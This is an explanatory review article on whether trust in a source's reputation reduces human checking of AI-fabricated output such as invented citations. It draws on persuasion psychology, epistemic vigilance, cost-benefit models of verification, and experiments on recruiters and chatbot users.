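# Source Reputation and Human Checking of Fabricated AI Output

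## What it means to trust a source and to check it

People judge a claim partly by where it comes from. A reader who would look up a stranger's figures often accepts a respected colleague's without checking, and the same goes for instruments, reference books and software. Reputation is what a checker believes about a source before looking at the output, whether that belief rests on the source's record, its name or what others say about it. Psychologists have long studied how reputation affects persuasion, and engineers have studied how it affects people who supervise automatic equipment. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make the subject more important. They are right often enough to earn trust, but they sometimes invent a quotation, a court ruling or a scientific paper. Do people who trust such a system check it less? Do they miss invented material as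 a result, and is checking less a mistake?

Suppose an analyst in a government department has used an AI system to prepare briefings for eight months, and as far as she knows, the briefings have been right. Today's briefing argues for a job-training programme and cites ten references. Nine are real papers. The tenth does not exist, although the reference gives a sensible title, three authors, a journal and a year.

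### Doubting, checking and relying

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle AI errors, distinguishes three things that people conflate when they talk about "trusting the AI". Skepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking, as when the analyst suspects that something is wrong with a reference. Verification is checking the response against one or more other sources, as when she looks the reference up. Reliance is letting the response affect a decision, as when she puts the briefing's claim into her advice to the minister.

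Doubting a reference, checking it and leaving it out can each occur without the others. With a noon deadline, the analyst can doubt the tenth reference and use it anyway. She can cut it without checking it because the paragraph reads better that way. Or she can look up all ten out of habit while doubting none of them, which seems to be common. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students. About 67% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, and only 16% disagreed that they generally trust the answers, so at least half the sample reports checking without distrust. These are single survey items, and people may overstate how often they check. Checking looks less common when researchers observe it directly. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's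 references drew the most attention of any system tested, but people hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12%, and satisfaction was still high.

Most studies examine only the last step, reliance. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine reliance, six also examine verification and two also examine skepticism, but none examines all three. This gap matters for anyone asking whether reputation reduces checking. If people accept more false answers from a system with a good name, they may have checked less, or they may have checked just as much and then believed the system over what they found.

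In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, while a browser extension recorded which pages each person opened. Some participants got a neutral chatbot and others a warm one, with emojis and friendly phrases. People agreed more often with the warm chatbot's wrong answers, though the evidence was not overwhelming (p = 0.03). Warmth made no detectable difference to whether they opened other web pages. Someone who saw only the final answers might easily have concluded that friendliness stops people checking.

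Reliance is also harder to measure than it sounds. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as an action, and point out that people rely on a system to save time or effort as well as because they trust it. The simplest measure counts how often a person's answer matches the AI's, which includes people who already agreed with it. Better measures record the person's own answer first. One of them, the weight of advice, is the fraction of the gap between the two answers that the person then moves towards the AI's. If the analyst puts the programme's cost at 100 million, the briefing says 200 million and she settles on 150 million, the weight is one half.

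### How a check can fail

Even if the analyst does check the tenth reference, the check may not verify it. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful verification, and an attempt can fail in several ways that still leave the analyst reassured.

She might ask the system whether the paper exists, but then she is relying on the source in question instead of checking its word against something else. Chatbots often give users little else to go on. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from real conversations. Among answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.33% contained a written-out web address.

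A reader who clicks the link in a fabricated reference might find a real paper, but not the one cited. If she does a quick search for the title, she might find an entry that seems to confirm the reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them.

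Effort alone does not make checking reliable either. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of the 199 participants opened ordinary web pages on all six questions and 63 opened none. When the chatbot was wrong, opening more such pages did not predict a correct answer. The test was hard because the researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict or mislead. Looking up whether a paper exists should be easier, provided the checker compares the right things.

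### Where a reputation comes from

The analyst's confidence in her system could have four quite different origins, and they deserve different amounts of respect.

The analyst has watched her system work. Such experience clearly influences whether people check: "I hardly ever check the results from Ai because it's usually pretty accurate," one respondent told Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, a US survey from May 2025. People can also lose this trust quickly. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of an automated fact-checking tool, one participant gave up on the tool for the rest of the session after an early wrong verdict, although 44 of the 45 verdicts assessed were correct. But the analyst has mostly observed an absence of complaints. Her system's track record, strictly, consists of the past outputs whose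 correctness somebody has established. If she looked up references for only the first two weeks, the system's eight-month reputation is based on a two-week track record.

Another basis for trust is stated accuracy, the figure a vendor or benchmark supplies. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) compared the effect of this figure with that of experience using the model. People judged whether faces were computer-generated with help from a model that was right 60% or 90% of the time, and the researchers told some of them the wrong figure. Participants still agreed more with the 90% model, even when told that it was right only 60% of the time. But they could see the faces and judge for themselves when the model was right, which the analyst cannot do with a paper she has never read.

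Reputation can also come from whoever stands behind the system, as when a bank's chatbot carries the bank's name. Blanchard and colleagues note that an organisation that posts a warning about errors also markets the tool as reliable, and that the marketing can suppress the doubt the warning is meant to raise. They add that researchers have barely studied the effect of a branded interface. People may also trust AI output because they trust the individual who checked it. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials that a teaching assistant had checked, one student said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA." That trust is sensible if the assistant did check the materials, as she had in this course. Another student said the verification label made him more critical, because he could question the material's depth instead of its accuracy.

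Finally, Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users confuse stylistic polish with reliability. The confusion is understandable with human writers, since a careful style often goes with careful work, but a language model writes just as smoothly when it has no facts to report. A pleasant interface may have a similar effect. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people said after a short session with an AI system that they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. They found the system easy to use but had no track record by which to judge it.

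### Fabrication and ordinary error

A fabrication is output, such as a citation, result, quotation or record, that is presented as real but corresponds to nothing real. It is still a fabrication if nobody meant to deceive. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) likewise counts inserting a non-existent reference without verifying it as a form of citation fabrication.

Ordinary citation errors differ from fabrications because the source exists. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a typist who writes "Smtih" for "Smith"; a reader can still find the paper. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to distinguish web addresses that have stopped working from invented ones. If a dead link has an archived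 copy, the page once existed. If it has none, the paper counts the address as invented. Across ten models and research agents, all older than today's best, 5–18% of cited addresses did not work and 3–13% were counted as invented. The test is approximate because the archive misses some pages that did exist.

Zhao and colleagues estimate the number of invented references statistically. They tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to known publications. Until late 2022, a roughly steady share failed to match because of garbled titles or obscure sources. They treat that share as ordinary error and the rise since then as invention, which gives about 147,000 invented references in 2025 across four large collections of papers. The method gives a good estimate of the total but cannot show whether any particular reference is fake.

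Ordinary mistakes often leave traces in the text, such as a column that doesn't add up or two pages that contradict each other. An invented reference has no such traces, because a language model builds it from the words most likely to appear in a reference on that subject. Ansari classified 100 invented references from 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Two-thirds were entirely invented, and most of those had titles that suited the field. Another 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors attached to a paper they never wrote. All 100 had got past expert reviewers, so the set excludes any clumsier fakes that reviewers caught. Even so, two contained obvious placeholders, including an author called "Firstname Lastname", which anyone who looked could have spotted without expertise.

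A fake reference is also harder to notice among real ones. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the growth came from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references failed to match, much like the analyst's briefing. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of computational linguistics papers, describes spotting such references by hand outside one's own field as nearly infeasible. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered a question about checking said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. The tenth reference in the briefing does neither, so this habit would not lead them to check it. Similar fakes have turned up in court filings, government reports and scientific papers.

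### Detection rate and misses

Whether the tenth reference gets through depends on whether the analyst checks it and on how good the check is. The detection rate is the chance that a check, once made, catches a fabrication that is there. A miss is a fabrication that the checker accepts. If *c* is the chance that she checks the reference at all, *d* is the detection rate, and she accepts whatever she has not caught, then

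chance of a miss = 1 − *c* × *d*.

Suppose she only checks whether a link opens a real paper. About 33 of the 100 fakes that Ansari classified had a working identifier that led to a different paper, so this check would have caught at most 67. If she tests three of her ten references at random, *c* is 0.3, *d* is at best 0.67, and the fake goes undetected about 80% of the time. If she tests all ten links, it goes undetected 33% of the time. If she instead picks three references at random and compares their title, authors and journal against an independent record, *d* is near 1, but she still misses the fake 70% of the time. Checking a few references carefully can therefore be less likely to catch the fake than checking all of them crudely. And if she picks the three that seem odd, a well-made fake has less than a 30% chance of being among them.

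Published figures often mix the two quantities. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to the preprint server arXiv pass moderation. This miss rate is weak evidence of how well moderators would do if they checked, because arXiv moderation does not include a systematic audit of reference lists. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) comes closer to a true detection rate. Its automated checker, run on fabrications that experts had confirmed, marked 66 as likely invented and 28 as partial matches. Whether the 28 count as caught depends on how a person responds to a partial match. Such tools also raise false alarms because some genuine works appear in no database, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cautions.

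### Three views of the analyst

One view is that people stop scrutinizing a source once it has a trusted name or a good record, so the analyst will accept the tenth reference because the source has been reliable for eight months. Another view is that she is right to check less, since her time is limited and checking a reliable source is less useful than checking an unreliable one. Others think the worry is factually wrong, because people are more suspicious of AI than deferential to it.

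These views differ on four questions, and there is relevant evidence on each: whether a source's name changes how closely people check its output, whether its track record does, whether more fabrications get through when people check less, and what people can infer about the next briefing from eight months of good ones.

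## The view that a trusted source switches off scrutiny

The best support for the idea that trust will stop the analyst from checking the tenth reference comes from persuasion experiments, in which the sources were human speakers and writers.

### Two ways of being persuaded

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that people change their minds by one of two routes. On the central route, people think through the arguments and agree if they hold up. On the peripheral route, they rely on a cue such as the speaker's expertise and think little about the issue. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, similarly distinguished systematic processing, in which people work through a message's arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule, such as that what experts say is usually true.

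Both theories assume that people try to save effort. A shortcut saves work, but Chaiken argued that it also leads people to accept or reject some conclusions they would have judged differently had they examined the arguments. She therefore expected people to examine the arguments when being right matters more to them than saving effort.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed a single process instead of two, in which a speaker's expertise and her arguments are both evidence and people use whatever they have the energy to take in. The difference matters less here because, on either account, a busy person will rely on the source's name when that is the easiest evidence to use.

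### How argument strength reveals scrutiny

Researchers cannot see how hard people are thinking about a message, so they infer it from what people believe afterwards. They write a strong and a weak version of the message with the same conclusion. Close readers should find the strong version much more convincing, while skimmers should find the two about equally convincing, so the gap in agreement between the versions indicates how much scrutiny the message received.

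*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) used this method with 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a strong or weak version of a recorded case for making final-year students pass an exam in their main subject. Both versions contained eight arguments. The strong version offered statistics and other data, including a claim that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a story about a friend of the speech's author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job.

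The researchers told some students that the recording was based on a report by a commission led by a Princeton professor, and others that a high-school class had written the report. They also told half the students that the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and the other half that it would come in ten years. The table gives average agreement in standardised units. Students who heard no recording scored −0.18.

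| Exam would start | Source of the report | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 | 1.02 |
| Next year | High-school class | 0.61 | −0.58 | 1.19 |
| In ten years | Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| In ten years | High-school class | −0.12 | −0.64 | 0.52 |

The arguments mattered a great deal and the source hardly at all when the exam was a year away, but the source mattered more when it was ten years away. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with magazine advertisements. A celebrity endorser had more influence on readers with little stake in the product, while argument quality had more influence on readers with a larger stake.

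These results show that people rely on the source when they are not scrutinising the message. The view about the analyst is true only if a trusted source also *causes* people to scrutinise less. The bottom two rows of the table suggest this may be true, because the gap is smaller for the commission (0.15) than for the high-school class (0.52). But the statistical analysis did not show that this difference was reliable, so it could be due to chance.

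The critics discussed in *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) consider the method circular. Petty and Cacioppo chose their strong arguments by testing which ones drew favourable thoughts, so it is unsurprising that those arguments persuade people who think about them. This objection is fair against the theory as an account of what makes an argument good, but weaker against the method as a measure of scrutiny, which only needs two versions that careful readers will judge differently.

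### Honesty as a reason to stop reading closely

In *Source Attributions and Persuasion*, Priester and Petty (1995) tested whether trust reduces scrutiny. They reasoned that people who want to be right but dislike mental effort will not scrutinize a message if they can assume that the speaker is truthful. In a preliminary study, honesty was the source characteristic most closely associated with giving an accurate message. They then varied how honest the source seemed in three experiments and measured how much people's opinions depended on scrutiny of the message.

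The researchers varied the source's honesty either by telling participants about his past honesty or by having him take an expected or unexpected position. A politician who calls for environmental protection in front of environmentalists may just want their votes, but if he argues against it, listeners tend to conclude that he means what he says. *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001) describes the third experiment, which paired expected and unexpected positions with strong and weak arguments. Participants trusted the source more when he took the unexpected position, and the strength of his arguments then had less effect on their opinions.

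Priester and Petty also measured participants' need for cognition, meaning how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In all three experiments, people who scored low scrutinised the message less when they assumed the source was honest, while people who scored high scrutinised it to the same degree whoever it came from. "Switches off" is therefore too strong, because perceived honesty only reduced scrutiny, and did so among people who were already less inclined to scrutinise.

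People who were told about a source's past honesty were in the situation closest to the analyst's, because they judged a new message knowing the source's record. However, they learned of that record from a description, while her confidence grew over months of use. In 2003, Priester and Petty reported a similar pattern in advertising, where people thought harder about an advertisement when they doubted the endorser's trustworthiness.

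Chaiken's two experiments support the view less strongly. In the first, 183 students read an interview with a university administrator who had either praised or insulted undergraduates and who gave either two or six arguments for a proposal. Students who expected to discuss the proposal later found six arguments more persuasive than two, and the administrator's likability made no significant difference. Students who did not expect to discuss it moved 2.59 points towards the likable administrator's position on a 15-point scale and 1.18 points towards the unlikable one's, and the number of arguments made no significant difference. The direct tests of whether the two groups responded differently were not significant (p = 0.24 and 0.25), so the evidence for two kinds of processing is weaker than these results suggest. The number of arguments is also a poor test of scrutiny because, as Petty,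 Cacioppo and Goldman pointed out, people can notice that a message contains many arguments without weighing any of them.

In the second experiment, Chaiken gave 80 students either one argument from a likable administrator or five from an unlikable one. When the proposal would take effect only years later, the single argument moved students 4.68 points and the five arguments moved them 2.18. When it would take effect soon, the five arguments did slightly better, 3.73 points against 2.78, though that difference could be chance. This time, the effect of the two messages differed significantly between the two timing groups.

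In the first experiment, Chaiken also secretly timed how long each student spent reading, a more direct sign of effort. Students who expected a discussion read for longer. She reported no such difference between students who read the likable administrator's message and those who read the unlikable one's, even though students rated the likable one more trustworthy, sincere and expert. He gained agreement with no sign that students had read his message less carefully. The warm chatbot that Yazan and colleagues tested fits this pattern.

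### Why honesty and expertise may work differently

An honest person says what she believes, and an expert is likely to believe what is true. Someone can have one of these qualities without the other, so a listener who accepts a claim unchecked is assuming both. If she already assumes the speaker knows the facts, a reputation for honesty may be enough to stop her checking. Expertise could also increase scrutiny, since a listener may learn more by studying an expert's argument closely.

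Ziegler, Diehl and Ruther (2002), in *Multiple Source Characteristics and Persuasion*, varied a source's honesty and expertise in the same experiment. The quality of the arguments affected people's opinions when the two characteristics clashed, as with an honest amateur or a dishonest expert, but not when they matched. People therefore showed little sign of scrutinising a source who was both honest and expert, as the view predicts. But the same was true of a source who was neither, perhaps because people could dismiss such a source without reading closely. If so, scrutiny may be highest when people are unsure what to make of a source, rather than simply rising as trust falls.

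Honesty is a particularly misleading guide to whether a source's references exist when the source is a language model. A person who invents a reference is usually being dishonest, so an honest colleague's references probably exist even if she has misread some of them. But the analyst's system may have invented the tenth paper even if she is right that it is not trying to mislead her.

### High stakes, prior opinions and surprises

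People pay attention when the outcome affects them, which limits this view considerably. The students in the 1981 experiment did so when the exam was a year away, and an analyst advising a minister presumably has more at stake than a student rating a recording. But attention offers less protection against fabrication than one might hope. The students who listened closely were more persuaded by the version with statistics, and they had no way to find out during the experiment whether the statistics were real. The experiments measure how closely people scrutinize a message's content, not whether they verify it. A convincing fake reference makes a briefing seem stronger to a careful reader who doesn't look it up.

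Close reading can even improve a source's reputation. Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin (2004), in *The Use of Heuristics in Persuasion*, noticed that argument quality in the 1981 experiment had affected the speaker's perceived qualifications more than the description of the source had. On an 11-point scale, students rated the speaker 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones, but 6.8 when they thought the report came from the commission and 5.7 when they thought it came from the high-school class. The researchers then asked 97 psychology students in Basel to read an article about the credit rules for their own degree. The author's stated expertise made no detectable difference to their opinions, but the quality of his arguments did, partly because good arguments made him seem more expert. Careful readers may therefore still be trusting an expert, but one whose expertise they inferred from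 the text. An AI system that supplies ten apt-looking references, one of them invented, could earn trust in the same way, and the invented reference could add to that trust.

Prior opinions also weaken the effect of a source. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined more than 50 sets of data comparing credible with non-credible sources. On average, a credible source increased agreement by 0.35 standard deviations. The effect was largest, at 0.75, among people who had no opinion on the subject and no deep knowledge of it. It was 0.46 among people who had no opinion but knew a lot, and 0.33 or less among people who already had an opinion. These figures measure agreement, so they do not show whether people scrutinised less, but they indicate that a source's reputation counts most when people have no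 prior opinion. The analyst is in that position with a paper she has never heard of, even if she has firm opinions about job training.

Having an opinion also doesn't guarantee that someone will weigh the arguments. In an experiment reported in PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, participants rated the quality of political arguments. Whether they agreed with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. A person who isn't swayed by a source's reputation may be relying on her existing opinion instead.

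The influence of a credible source can also fade. Kumkale and colleagues found that the largest effect, 0.75, had dropped to 0.35 when researchers measured opinions again, typically a couple of weeks later. Albarracín and colleagues (2017) showed that a source's influence can instead grow with time. Neither change matters much to someone with a deadline the same day.

Surprise may be a better safeguard, because people often look harder at something they did not expect. Petty, Fleming and colleagues tested this by having 288 students read an article proposing free tuition for either minority students or the children of alumni, in return for service to the university. The writer belonged to one of these groups and supported either his own group or the other one. In an earlier check, writers who supported the other group had surprised readers without seeming any more trustworthy. The gap between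 strong and weak arguments was 1.29 points on a nine-point scale when the writer supported the other group, and only 0.21 when he supported his own. Surprise increased scrutiny mainly among people with a low need for cognition, the kind of people whose scrutiny had dropped when Priester and Petty made a source seem honest.

The result was different when a surprise also made the writer seem more honest. In a separate experiment, 66 students were surprised when a finalist for a scholarship wrote that somebody else deserved it, but they also rated him as more trustworthy than a finalist who argued for himself (1.86 against 0.83 on a scale from −3 to 3). In the 1995 research, surprises of this sort were associated with *less* scrutiny. Petty, Fleming and colleagues concluded that trust outweighs surprise when both are present, although they did not compare how the two kinds of surprise affect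 scrutiny within one experiment. Surprise also cannot help with the tenth reference, because nothing about it looks unusual.

### What the view predicts for AI

If the view is right, people should judge good and bad output more alike as their trust in a system grows. The measure is the same gap that the persuasion researchers used:

gap = share of correct outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted.

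Suppose people using an unfamiliar system accept 90% of its real references and 40% of its invented ones, a gap of 50 points. With a trusted system, they accept 95% of the real ones and 80% of the invented ones, so the gap shrinks to 15 points, as we would expect if trust switched off scrutiny. If they instead accepted 95% and 45%, the gap would still be 50 points. They would believe the trusted system slightly more but tell real references from invented ones as well as before. People accept more invented references in both cases, so that increase alone doesn't show whether they have become worse at telling the two apart.

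Research on AI can avoid the circularity of the persuasion experiments, which relied on readers' reactions to define a weak argument, because researchers can plant references they know are false. But if a fake can only be exposed by looking it up, people who only read closely will accept real and fake references at about the same rate, however much they trust the system. A researcher could then conclude that trust makes no difference, even though the test could not have detected a difference. A good test therefore also has to record whether people look up the references.

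The persuasion research also suggests that the effect should be largest among people who dislike effortful thinking, on subjects they know little about, and when little depends on the answer. Experiments on peer review can test the effect of a famous name, and studies of people monitoring automated equipment can test the effect of a good record. The view would be weakened if people looked up as many references from a trusted system as from a less trusted one and told real from fake equally well, even if they accepted a few more fakes because they were readier to believe everything the trusted system produced.

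## The view that checking a reliable source less is rational

The persuasion experiments suggest that trust can reduce scrutiny, but they do not show that reducing it is a mistake. The analyst has limited time. If she spends it looking up references from a system that rarely invents any, she has less left for the briefing's cost estimates or the work of a colleague who is often wrong. On this view, a source's record is evidence about its next output, so she would be unreasonable to ignore that record when deciding what to check.

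### Vigilance and evidence about the source

Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from other people. Vigilance takes effort, so people adjust it to the situation. It is compatible with trust, but not with blind trust. The paper compares it to walking down a crowded street, where a pedestrian trusts strangers not to bump into her but still keeps a loose watch on where they are going, mostly without noticing, and watches more closely when someone looks aggressive or distracted.

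Some earlier experiments suggested that people were more gullible than this. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues gave people sentences about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then signalled whether each was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true, as if they had accepted them first and needed a further step to reject them. Sperber and colleagues reply that it didn't matter to the participants if a Monishna was not a star, so they had no reason to spend effort on the question. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran similar experiments with statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared.

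The pedestrian can see an erratic walker coming, but the analyst can't tell a well-made fake reference from a real one by looking at it. She has to decide how vigilant to be based on something else, most obviously what she knows about the source.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how laypeople can reasonably decide which experts to believe when they lack the time, money or ability to become experts themselves. Some philosophers hold that a hearer may believe whatever anyone tells her unless she has a reason not to. Goldman leaves open whether they are right, but argues that facts about the speaker matter either way. A hearer has much better grounds for accepting a sophisticated mathematical proposition from a passer-by she recognises as a mathematics professor than from a nine-year-old. Similarly, a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed can reasonably believe someone nearby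 who describes the passing traffic, until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

By the same reasoning, good evidence about the analyst's system can justify her in accepting a reference she has not looked up. But Goldman distinguishes people who know a subject from people who are merely widely believed to know it, and only actual knowledge makes the next answer more likely to be right. Sperber and colleagues add that a speaker may be competent on one topic and not on another. Tracking competence topic by topic is hard, so people often settle for a general impression. The analyst may have formed her good impression of the system mainly from the summaries she reads, and hardly at all from its references, most of which she does not look up.

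### When a check is worth its cost

Evidence about a source bears on whether to believe a reference. Whether to check it also depends on what a mistake would cost and what the check would cost. A person who wants to keep the total cost down should check when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the output is fabricated, *d* is the detection rate, *L* is the loss she avoids by catching a fabrication, and *c* is here the cost of a check, not the chance of making one. Multiplying *p* by *d* gives the chance that the reference is fake and the check catches it, so the left-hand side is what a check saves on average.

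Suppose a check costs $20 of the analyst's time and catches 80% of fabrications. The table shows how much the check saves on average as the system improves.

| Chance of fabrication | Loss of $5,000 | Loss of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $80 | $1,600 |
| 0.1% | $4 | $80 |

When the system invents one reference in fifty, she should check both kinds. When it invents one in a thousand, a $20 check on the $5,000 reference saves only $4 on average, so she is right to skip it. The check on the $100,000 reference saves $80 on average, so it is still worth making. A check pays for itself only when more than $1,250 is at stake at the higher rate, or more than $25,000 at the lower rate.

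A good record therefore justifies less checking overall, but not the same reduction everywhere. This conflicts with the habit of trusting or distrusting a system as a whole. The analyst might reasonably stop looking up background references but still look up the one study that the minister will quote in parliament.

A cheaper check can be worth making even when the thorough one is not. Testing only whether a link opens a real paper would have caught at most 67% of the fakes that Ansari classified. At a fabrication rate of 0.1%, that test would still save about $3.35 on the $5,000 reference, so it would be worth making if it cost $1. All of this assumes that she knows *p*, and she may not learn much about it from a few weeks of looking things up.

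### When fewer checks let more fabrications through

A person can follow this rule correctly and still let more fabrications through than before. While the analyst checks everything, the share of references that are fabricated and get past her is *p* × (1 − *d*). With a fabrication rate of 2% and a detection rate of 80%, that is 0.4%. If she then stops checking altogether, every fabrication gets through, and the share is simply the new *p*. Misses fall only if

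new *p* < old *p* × (1 − *d*),

so the system's fabrication rate has to drop below 0.4%. An improvement from 2% to 1% would halve the number of fabrications and still raise the number of misses two and a half times. An improvement to 0.1% would cut misses to a quarter of what they were.

The break-even point is harder to reach when the abandoned check was effective. If the analyst had been comparing title, authors and journal against an independent record and catching 99% of fakes, she would have missed fabrications in only 0.02% of references. The system's fabrication rate would have to fall a hundredfold, from 2% to 0.02%, before she could stop checking without missing more fakes. If it fell only to 0.1%, she would miss five times as many as before.

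The break-even point for misses also differs from the point at which checking stops being worthwhile. For a $5,000 loss, a $20 check with an 80% detection rate stops paying for itself when *p* falls below 0.5%. If the rate is now 0.45%, the analyst saves money by not checking. Her average cost per reference is $22.50, compared with $40 when she checked everything at the old rate of 2% ($20 for the check and $20 for the fabrications it missed). But slightly more fabrications get through than before (0.45% of references, up from 0.4%). Someone who cares about total cost will still think this an improvement, but it may not satisfy people who want to keep invented papers out of government documents.

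If the department responds to a better system by ordering more than four times as many briefings, the total number of missed fabrications rises despite the improvement from 2% to 0.1%.

### When the checker does not bear the loss

The rule's answer depends on how much a person stands to lose. Suppose an invented reference would cost the analyst the equivalent of $5,000 in embarrassment and damaged prospects, but would cost her department $100,000. At a fabrication rate of 0.1%, a check that costs $20 is worth $4 to her and $80 to the department. She is therefore sensible to skip a check that her employer would want her to make. Other people may lose as well, because later papers can repeat an invented reference, as Zhao and colleagues found.

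An employer could offer a bonus to encourage checking, but the bonus needed grows as the system improves. Suppose the department cannot see whether the analyst has checked a reference, only whether it turns out to be real, and pays her a bonus for each real one. Checking raises her chance of earning the bonus by *p* × *d*, so the bonus must be at least $20 ÷ (*p* × *d*) to cover her effort. That is $1,250 per reference at a fabrication rate of 2%, and $25,000 at 0.1%. Almost all of the money would be spent on references that would have been real anyway. At the 0.1% rate, an unchecked reference with $100,000 at stake costs the department only $100 on average, so accepting the occasional fake is cheaper than paying the bonus. A $20 check would still be worth the money if the department could buy it directly.

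Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary of their research by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, an organisation in this position may limit its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people more engaged.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and the worker values every dollar equally, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More elaborate schemes, such as bonuses for accuracy across a whole batch, may slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero. The proof assumes that workers care only about pay and effort, which is too bleak for many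 professions. It also assumes that pay depends only on accuracy, so it does not cover employers who can observe the checking directly or who plant known errors.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose both how much of a task to delegate to an AI and how hard to verify its output, weighing the chance of success against their own effort. Each worker ends up doing the task herself, delegating and verifying, or delegating without verifying. Her payoff is linear in the share of work she delegates, so she does best by delegating everything or nothing. Two workers with almost the same skill at spotting errors can therefore behave very differently, even though neither is biased or misinformed about the AI.

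Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with an example of how a better AI can lead to worse work. A worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and the AI 65% of the time. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to her institution. Suppose she cannot spot the AI's errors at all, and the effort of doing the task is equivalent to losing 1 unit. Delegating would lose her 1.4 units on average because the AI succeeds less often, so she does the task herself. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating loses her only 0.7 units and saves her 1 unit of effort, so she hands the task over and doesn't check the result. The success rate drops from 75% to 70%. The institution loses 1.3 units from the lower success rate and gains 0.3 from the saved effort, because in this example it bears 30% of the burden of the worker's effort.

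This holds only while the AI is worse than the worker. Once it succeeds more often than she does, handing over the task raises the success rate even if she never checks. Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to one clinician from a set of diagnostic data. The clinician matched the experts' diagnoses in 17 of 38 cases alone and in 15 with the AI's help, while taking about a third less time. The lower score fits the worry, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

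### The recruiters who fell asleep at the wheel

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports the best-known experiment on whether better AI makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which candidates to interview for a job that needed mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew which decisions were right. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and he told those with an AI how accurate it was.

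Recruiters reviewed the first four applications without AI and the next eight with it, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, for which they received no feedback. Besides their hourly wage, recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each AI's figure in the table is the average for recruiters without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effect for that AI. The figures exclude 19 people who failed an attention check.

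| AI's accuracy | Followed its advice | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% system spent substantially longer on each application than those with the 85% system, by about 11 seconds, and they followed the system's advice much less often. But the 85% group spent about as long as people who had no AI. The weaker system therefore seems to have made people more careful than usual, rather than the better one making them less careful. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application hardly differed between the groups.

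The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that gave more credit for being confidently right. On that scale, the 75% group scored about 0.2 points higher, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker system's benefit.

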